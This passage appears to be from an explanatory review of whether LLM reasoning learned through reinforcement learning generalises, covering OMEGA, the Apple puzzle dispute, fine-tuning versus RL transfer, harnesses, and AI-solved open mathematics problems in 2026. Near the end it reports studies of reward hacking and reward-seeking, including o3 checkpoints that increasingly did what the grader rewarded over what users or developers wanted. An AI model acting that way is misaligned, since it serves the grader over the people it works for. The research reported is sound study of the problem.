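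Transformative generalisation means dropping the practised method for a different one. For example, a training problem asks how many five-letter words one can form from three c's, two a's and two t's. The usual method is to take each possible number of c's and add up the cases. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases takes longer as n grows, so it is quicker to start with all 3ⁿ strings of length n and subtract the three impossible ones, which repeat a single letter n times, to get 3ⁿ − 3.

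After training, accuracy on these altered problems stayed near zero in most of the experiments. It rose by 10 points in one, but the researchers read the responses and found that the model was still using the old method, on variants easy enough for that method to work. In another experiment, on finding the rank of a matrix, the untrained model solved 70% of the altered problems. Training raised accuracy by 56 points on the ordinary problems but lowered it by 30 points on the altered ones.

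The matrix result is more informative than the scores near zero because the model already had a working approach, and training made it less likely to succeed with it. Where the score started near zero, training rewarded only the familiar method, so nothing encouraged the model to look for another. The training set of a thousand problems of one or two kinds was also far narrower than DeepSeek's. *OMEGA* therefore shows that training on a narrow set of problems can entrench a method, but it is weaker evidence about models trained on a wide mixture.

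However, R1, a model roughly a hundred times larger, shows signs of a shift similar to the switch from derivation to enumeration. *OMEGA* examined R1's reasoning in incorrect responses to matrix-rank problems, which can be solved by a mechanical procedure. Explicit calculation made up about 65% of the reasoning at the easiest level but less than 40% at the seventh, where guesses about the answer had replaced much of it. The remaining calculations were more accurate than at easier levels, so arithmetic slips were not the main problem.

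### The puzzle dispute of 2025

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made failures of this kind widely known. They tested R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a distilled model on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

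On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when given the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle.

The researchers also compared reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length, pairing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on the largest. Long reasoning therefore let the models solve larger puzzles, but did not give them a procedure they could follow at any size.

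*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes that these failures show a limit on reasoning. It argues that the models hit output limits, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The complaint about impossible puzzles was correct, because River Crossing can't be solved for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues left those cases out of a revised version. They point out that the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

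Output limits explain the failures only on the largest towers. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves. At about ten tokens a move, one complete list takes 41,000 of the 64,000 tokens allowed, and the prompt called for complete lists in both the reasoning and the answer. The revised paper drops towers of more than 12 disks for this reason. But accuracy had already begun to collapse at seven or eight disks. Eight disks need only 255 moves, which fit easily, and the first mistake typically came around move 40.

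A model's performance can collapse suddenly without any change in how it reasons, though. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes 31 moves without a mistake in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8%, and 1,023 moves almost never. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule this out by having R1 always choose its most likely token, and it still failed at eight disks. That removes mistakes caused by random sampling, but a model can also make occasional mistakes for other reasons.

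The River Crossing result is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. This supports the objection that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. It also suggests that the models relied heavily on familiar examples, which is closer to Apple's original point than to its critics' view.

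Some critics asked why the models were not allowed to write programs. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself, and that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. That is a fair reason, but the restriction narrows the test. A model that can write a correct general program for a new puzzle has a procedure that works at any size, even if it would lose track of the steps when carrying them out itself.

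Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the exact sizes at which they failed are now mostly of historical interest. Newer models have shown the same broad pattern on a harder test. Zhang's *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)* describes LongCoT, a 2026 collection of 2,500 problems made of connected parts. Frontier models could solve the parts one at a time but scored below 10% overall.

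### Training examples that allow shortcuts

A model may fail to combine skills because its training examples never required it to. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model, to write short programs that transform coloured grids. They call an example irreducible if no simpler program produces the same result. Flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom is not irreducible, because rotating the grid 180 degrees has the same effect. A model can solve that example with the single rotation and learn nothing about combining two steps.

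Ma and Anand found that supervised fine-tuning on a handful of irreducible examples, which cannot be solved by a shortcut, was enough to teach composition, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts taught none. Reinforcement learning preserved the skill but did not extend it to deeper combinations. That limit probably does not hold for every task, because Yuan and colleagues' model did learn deeper combinations of string functions through reinforcement learning. However, their training problems required nesting two functions, which fits Ma and Anand's point that the examples must not allow shortcuts.

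### Programs that split the task

Alex Zhang doubts that the low scores on LongCoT show that models cannot combine what they know. In July 2026, he and Omar Khattab argued in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* that this ability depends on the harness, the program that surrounds a model and controls what it sees. On its own, a model combines skills poorly once a task goes beyond its training. According to shashikant86's summary in *RLM Code*, the harness can compensate by controlling how the model divides the work, calls other models and stores intermediate results, so better generalisation does not have to come from training a larger network on longer tasks.

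A model might reliably add up 20 receipts but make mistakes with 600. Zhang and Khattab study a kind of harness called a Recursive Language Model, in which the model can split the receipts into 30 batches, send each batch to a new model call, and combine the 30 totals. No call is larger than the tasks in training, so the model can handle the unfamiliar task as a set of familiar ones. Zhang and Khattab report that a model trained this way on short tasks could handle tasks 8 to 32 times as long.

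The same mechanism could backfire if the model carried over the wrong way of combining results, such as adding up the batches when the task asks for the largest receipt. Hurley (2026) tested for this in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* and found that the trained model never applied the wrong strategy more often than the base model did. The one accuracy result that seemed to show harm varied with the random seed. Hurley also notes that Ben Burtenshaw had reproduced the positive transfer with a small model, Qwen3-4B.

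These results concern the model and the program together, and the model alone may still fail at 600 receipts. This hardly matters to someone who needs the total, but it matters more for deciding what the training taught. If the model works out how to divide a new task, dividing tasks is part of its skill, but if a developer writes the division into the program, the developer has supplied the step that the model could not generalise.

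Splitting also suits some tasks better than others. Park, Kaur and Arora warn that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems, and a task 32 times as long may still have the same structure. A Tower of Hanoi is easy to split, because moving eight disks means moving seven, then the largest, then the seven again. The word-counting problem in *OMEGA* can't be split this way, because solving it depends on noticing that the impossible words are easier to count. Splitting the cases among 30 copies of the model would only speed up the slow method.

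## Does reasoning learned on mathematics and code carry over to other subjects?

R1-Zero is the cleanest large-scale case, because DeepSeek gave it no fine-tuning on conversation, writing or other general tasks. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares R1-Zero with its base model, R1, and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model conventionally trained from the same base. Scores are percentages, and DeepSeek reported the base model's scores on only some tests.

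| Test | Task | Base model | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science questions | – | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended writing and requests | – | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |
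| Aider-Polyglot | Editing programs | – | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |

R1-Zero did better than its base model on exam and factual questions but worse on following instructions. It beat DeepSeek-V3 by almost 17 points on graduate science but scored far lower on open-ended requests.

The science result can't be credited to mathematics and code alone, because R1-Zero was also trained on multiple-choice science questions. Nearly half of these were in chemistry and almost a third in biology, and GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics. The ten-point rise on SimpleQA is closer to transfer from mathematics and code, although some of DeepSeek's logic problems also tested general knowledge. Training on such problems could hardly have taught the model many new facts, so it probably got better at recalling facts from pretraining.

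Some of the losses come from how the model presents its answers. After its reasoning, R1-Zero gave only the final answer, which is enough for a mathematics problem but not for a request to write a letter. It also did poorly at editing programs, although programming was one of its training subjects. A model can therefore struggle as much with an unfamiliar kind of response as with an unfamiliar subject.

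R1 did far better than R1-Zero on general tests, but reinforcement learning on reasoning problems doesn't explain all of the improvement. DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on about 178,000 general examples, some with a chain of thought written by DeepSeek-V3, and trained it on 66,000 general prompts with learned reward models. On the law questions in MMLU-Pro, R1 scored 66.7% and DeepSeek-V3 55.1%, a wider gap than in mathematics. But R1 may have learned to reason about such questions partly by imitating DeepSeek-V3's chains of thought.

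The improvement in o1 was also uneven. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI measured gains over GPT-4o of 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. In OpenAI's blind comparisons of responses to open-ended prompts, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some natural language tasks. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training problems, so the physics gain could reflect practice in physics as well as transfer from mathematics.

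### Does imitation transfer worse?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning produces skills that carry over, while supervised fine-tuning makes a model memorise. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images on two tasks, then changed the rules of the tasks.

In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a 2, a 4, an 8 and a king, 2 + 4 + 8 + 10 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different solution, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4. In a navigation task, the model practised giving compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left".

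| Task with changed rules | Starting score (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The fine-tuned model's collapse in navigation suggests that it kept giving compass directions. Reinforcement learning avoided the collapse, but it added only three or four points in the card game. It also started from a model that had already had some fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers. The experiment changed the rules within a task, a much smaller shift than a change of subject.

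In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their general abilities, while fine-tuned ones often lost them. These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems with each method. The fine-tuned version imitated correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The reinforcement learning version used GRPO, with a reward for correct answers.

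| Model | Mathematics (%) | Other reasoning (%) | Non-reasoning tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Each figure is an average over four tests. The "other reasoning" tests covered science, programming, planning and medicine, and the non-reasoning tests included conversation and following instructions. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.

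To measure transfer, they divide the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests),

where the relative gain on a test is (new score − base score) / base score. On non-reasoning tasks, the index was +29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for fine-tuning. But a relative gain can be huge when the base score is low. Almost nine-tenths of the +29 comes from one test of questions in conversation, on which the base model scored only 10%.

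Answer format may also explain much of the damage from fine-tuning. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a response contains made-up information, the fine-tuned model scored 2.3%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the grader probably couldn't read most of the model's answers.

Fine-tuning, however, changed the model's behaviour more than reinforcement learning did. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, they found that reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the response, while fine-tuning had changed 158. Many of the 158 were words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which the model had picked up from long mathematical solutions.

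### Longer training and more examples

Later studies found that fine-tuning can transfer well under better conditions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the same Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. When they continued for eight passes, scores in other subjects often fell at first, then rose above the base model's. Responses tended to be longest when scores were lowest.

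By the end of training, the model had improved from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions. It also rose from 54.7% to 72.8% on HaluEval, which further suggests that Huan and colleagues' very low score came from answer format. Stopping training early can therefore make imitation look worse than it is. Weaker base models benefited less and tended to copy the length of the solutions but not their useful habits.

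Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that these comparisons between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning also give fine-tuning less data. Their reinforcement learning run used eight rollouts per problem, while fine-tuning usually gets one correct solution per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

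Fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning when it used one solution per problem. It came close with about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the reinforcement learning run had produced. It caught up when the researchers added about 98,000 wrong solutions to match the run's total number of rollouts. Wrong solutions may help because many of their steps are correct. Fine-tuning on a mixture of solutions from two models did better than reinforcement learning.

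Exploration was still necessary, because 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a model trained to copy such solutions can transfer to other subjects as well as the model that produced them, if it has enough examples. On MMLU-Pro, reinforcement learning raised the base model's score from 9.2%, about what guessing would achieve on questions with up to ten options, to 45.7%. Much of that gain probably came from giving answers in a format the grader could read.

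*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reported that supervised fine-tuning, given suitable data, can match or beat reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that poor transfer may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage because it generates suitable examples during training.

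### Which subjects benefit from training elsewhere

Most of this work trains on mathematics alone. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on six subjects, one at a time, with 3,000 problems for each:

- mathematics
- programming
- science
- logic, including grid puzzles and puzzles about working out the order of a set of objects from clues
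- simulation, or predicting what a program will do without running it
- questions about tables

Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects, but they improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on problems from those subjects. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to pretraining data, which contains plenty of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three. In their view, reinforcement learning on almost any reasoning task can bring out skills familiar from pretraining, but models need to practise unfamiliar skills directly.

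This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens skills from pretraining, but leaves room for new ones. In a larger training run on all six subjects, Cheng and colleagues' models solved logic-grid puzzles that their base models did not solve in the same number of attempts. However, the researchers inferred how familiar each subject was rather than measuring it in Qwen's training data, which Alibaba has not published. The subjects also differ in difficulty and answer format.

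Practice on logic puzzles helps most reliably with other logic puzzles, but training on a game can sometimes improve other subjects too. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on long solutions to the number game Countdown. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 14.7% to 41.7% on the 2024 AIME, from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond, but it got slightly worse at following instructions. Countdown contains no chemistry or programming, so the model probably benefited from habits such as checking and backtracking. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, hardly improved in mathematics after the same training. These models learned by imitation, so the result shows that such habits can transfer, but not that rewarding models for solving the game would teach them.

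Knowledge-heavy subjects seem to benefit least. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics, programming or both raised average accuracy by 11.1 points on mathematics tests and 5.8 on programming tests. On tests of law, medicine, finance and fact-checking, average accuracy fell by 0.3 points. These averages are not very stable, because individual models' changes outside their training subjects ranged from −28 to +24 points.

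In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1, on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects. Mathematics training raised scores in mathematics by 3.1 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 1.8. The same training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so the loss is not universal.

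The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge-heavy tests. Such small models may contain too little knowledge of law or medicine for better reasoning to help, whichever subject they are trained on. That could explain why mathematics training didn't improve their scores on knowledge-heavy tests, even if reasoning skill does transfer.

*When Domains Interact* (2026), which studies GRPO on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, reports that training on one subject may help another but not vice versa, and that the order of training matters. Cheng and colleagues found that removing problems of unsuitable difficulty improved performance in the training subject but harmed transfer to others. Pang and Wang, who studied shifts within a single task, cite cases in which strategies such as case analysis carried over to new domains, but they warn that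 these cases do not establish a general rule.

### Where long reasoning helps less

Ren and colleagues also measured how much the long chains of thought contribute by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with and without them. Both training sets included the short worked solution and the final answer to each problem.

| Test | Without long reasoning (%) | With long reasoning (%) | Difference (points) |
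|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.0 | 66.0 | +49.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.3 | 63.3 | +15.0 |
| Programming | 40.3 | 55.1 | +14.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.1 | 74.4 | +5.3 |
| HaluEval | 70.9 | 72.8 | +1.9 |
| Following instructions | 71.7 | 68.9 | −2.8 |

Long reasoning helped much more on difficult problems with checkable answers than on general questions. On open-ended requests, a reward model scored the version without long reasoning higher, at 2.11 compared with 1.42. The pattern had exceptions in the 8-billion-parameter version of the experiment, where long reasoning added 15 points on HaluEval but did not improve programming results.

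Many general questions need less working out. If a model hasn't learned the capital of a country, generating a thousand more tokens is unlikely to help, whereas the answer to an AIME problem can be derived from the problem itself. Models also have less opportunity to practise on open-ended tasks. Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing and open-ended questions can have several good answers, whose quality depends on context and preference, so a simple rule can't score them. Learned judges can score these answers, but using them in training risks reward hacking.

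A model trained on tasks with checkable answers may still learn to write reasoning that does not affect its answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this with tasks from a collection that extends well beyond mathematics and programming. On a geometry task, reinforcement learning tended to produce intermediate calculations that a reader could check and that influenced the answer. As the paper's title indicates, this does not happen on every task. Higher accuracy on a new subject is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to reason about that subject.

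### Why variety might matter

A model trained on one kind of problem can earn rewards with methods that don't work on other kinds. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

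A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a general strategy, such as checking each answer against the question, starts out 100 times less common than a shortcut that works in only one environment. Whenever a strategy works on a problem, the update multiplies that strategy's relative weight by 1.01. After 1,000 updates in the environment where both work, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the shortcut is still 100 times as common.

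If the same 1,000 updates are spread over 100 environments, each with its own shortcut, each shortcut gets only ten updates, which increase its weight by about 10%. The general strategy gets all 1,000, which multiply its weight by about 21,000. It starts out much less common than any one shortcut but ends up about 190 times as common.

The calculation assumes that strengthening a strategy in one environment strengthens it equally in the others. If learning to check answers in algebra doesn't also make a model better at checking legal arguments, training in varied environments gives the general strategy no advantage. The weak transfer that Hu and colleagues found suggests that this assumption often fails, at least in small models.

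Some indirect evidence suggests that training on a variety of methods helps reasoning carry over to other subjects. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in their mathematical solutions and found 138, most of them rare. Larger training sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often, and more successfully, on general exam questions. But the larger sets also meant more training, which could explain the improvement, and the language model may have mislabelled some methods.

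Ren and colleagues found that repetition can matter more than variety when the training budget is fixed. Eight passes through 2,500 mathematics solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. The experiment used imitation within one subject, so it does not test the framework directly, but it shows that adding variety hurts performance if the model doesn't see each kind of example often enough to learn from it.

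A strategy that works across environments may be one that developers don't want. One example is reward-seeking, where a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that, whatever the user asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that following the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

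The reward-seeking study also tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. Reward-seeking therefore increased over a real training run, but comparing stages of a single run can't show whether variety was the cause.

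## What do solutions to open research problems show?

Open research problems are a stronger test of reach beyond the training data than new contest problems, which can usually be solved with standard methods, because nobody has published a solution for a model to recall. In 2026, AI models solved many open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved in November with the help of internal Claude models.

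A problem can be listed as open by mistake, though. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of Erdős problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on Bloom's list changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and people had solved some of them years earlier. A model's solution to an obscure problem is therefore weak evidence against recall until someone has searched the literature. An overlooked solution is very unlikely for a famous problem that many specialists follow.

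### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 of them. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried.

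Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens.

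OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. For 42% of the problems, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof is much better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct final answer alone.

One solution to a famous open problem would be enough evidence against recall, so the 6% success rate doesn't weaken that evidence. The model did fail on the vast majority of problems of this difficulty, but the rate depends heavily on who picks the problems. In June, the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second round of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

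### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true", involves up to three variables. The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, is the conjecture that the worst-case time must grow exponentially, meaning that for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every problem with n variables in fewer than 2^(δn) steps.

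OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If the exponent were n / log₂ n, for example, it would be about 102 for 1,024 variables, compared with 1,024 for trying every choice. The algorithm also counts the choices that satisfy the list, which is harder than finding out whether any do. A Lean proof confirms the result.

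According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The account leaves out who chose the problem and how many others the model had tried. OpenAI's model reached its refutation independently, and the company announced it on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

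Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis and its stronger version in many other proofs. One paper in Anthropic's bibliography, by Backurs and Indyk, shows that the edit distance between two texts (the fewest single-character changes that turn one into the other) cannot be computed much faster than known methods allow unless the stronger version is false. The October result shows that the stronger version is false. A model that only repeated what it had read would have treated the hypothesis as probably true.

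The model had plenty of related work to draw on. The bibliography has 92 entries, including a 2024 paper by Björklund and Kaski proving that two other conjectures about the difficulty of computation can't both be true. But because people helped to revise the paper, we can't tell from the bibliography which of these works the model used to find the algorithm. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So specialists could easily follow the central idea once they had seen it, although none had found it.

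### Old and new ideas in one proof

In another of OpenAI's October results, the known ideas are easier to separate from the new ones. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a procedure that could tell whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no such procedure exists. The same question about fractions remained open. The questions differ because an equation such as 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers.

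Mathematicians planned to settle the question about fractions by finding an equation in t and some other unknowns that has a solution in fractions exactly when t is a whole number. To learn whether y² = x³ − 2 has a whole-number solution (it does, x = 3 and y = 5), they could then add a copy of that equation for x and another for y, and ask whether all three equations have a common solution in fractions. A procedure for fractions would therefore also decide whether any equation has a whole-number solution, which the 1970 theorem rules out. The plan failed because nobody could find the equation for t.

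Leech and colleagues explain that the model's 62-page proof avoids the need for that equation. It relies instead on two other new results from the same release, one about elliptic curves (the family of equations that includes y² = x³ − 2) and one about a related topic called Fontaine–Mazur modularity. The question, the 1970 theorem and the plan were already known, but the way around the missing equation and the two supporting results were new. OpenAI's model abandoned the standard plan, whereas the small models in *OMEGA* kept using a practised method on problems that called for a different one.

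Other October proofs rely more on known ideas. One, in a 199-page paper, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at ½. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from slivers at the edges of the strip. The model excluded them from the region above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after others are filtered out, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues cite the mathematician Frank Calegari's view that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

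Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a similar case. A favourite trick of Roman Sauer's is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He was stunned to find the trick, along with two papers that use it, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had probably learned the trick from published work, but nobody had applied it to those problems.

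### Are the successes mainly counterexamples?

One counterexample can disprove a general claim, and a computer may find it by generating and testing many candidates. If most AI results were of this kind, they would be stronger evidence of search ability than of reasoning. In the summer of 2026, it was plausible that most were. The July post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* remarked on how good machines were getting at finding counterexamples. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* divided AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

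Most later AI results are not counterexamples. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-mentioned open problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Even refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis took more than a lucky find, because the model had to prove that its algorithm works on every 3-SAT problem.

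Other results have been described as new applications of known techniques, and that description has held up better. It fits Sauer's example and much of the zeta function result, but it also fits a lot of human mathematics. Sauer quotes a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them.

### Pretraining, reward and search

These solutions show that such models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. The models may still be combining techniques they have learned. In controlled experiments on small models, reinforcement learning mostly produced new combinations of existing skills, and a large model has far more skills to combine. The solutions also provide little evidence about other subjects, because mathematics is a standard part of both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

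Nobody outside the laboratories can tell how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and search at the time of use each contributed to these results. OpenAI describes the model behind the October manuscripts only as an "internal frontier model". It attributes an earlier set of results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, to an internal version of Astra, which was then its next major model. Anthropic attributes the 3-SAT result to an internal research model and gives the model's token count, but does not describe its training. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the October results, along with the prompts. These show how the finished model worked on the problems, but not how it learned to solve them.

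DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training, but a laboratory could now use Lean to check a model's proofs and reward the valid ones. Neither company said in its account of its October results whether it did this. Outsiders also can't sample the base models, so they can't compare coverage before and after training.

The token counts put some limits on what search can explain. The 14 million tokens behind the 3-SAT algorithm would fill about 430 rollouts at R1-Zero's original length limit, similar to the number of attempts in many pass@k experiments. That is far too few for blind search, since a proof that required 20 decisions with five plausible options each would have about 95 trillion combinations. The model must therefore have favoured promising steps from the start or learned from its failures along the way.

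Search still mattered in a case Anthropic described in August. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased Claude model to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. This second attempt produced a new lower bound, a lesser result about the zeta function, but did not prove the hypothesis. The two sessions used 31 million tokens. Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going", so the mathematics came from the model, but Sumner decided that it should continue after the first 650 ideas failed.

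### Research without an answer to check

A proof is either valid or not, but much of research depends on judging which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this judgement by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of about five points on 92 pairs, so the best model was only slightly better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scored below it.

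Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) found a very different result in *TasteVal*, which covers eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts.

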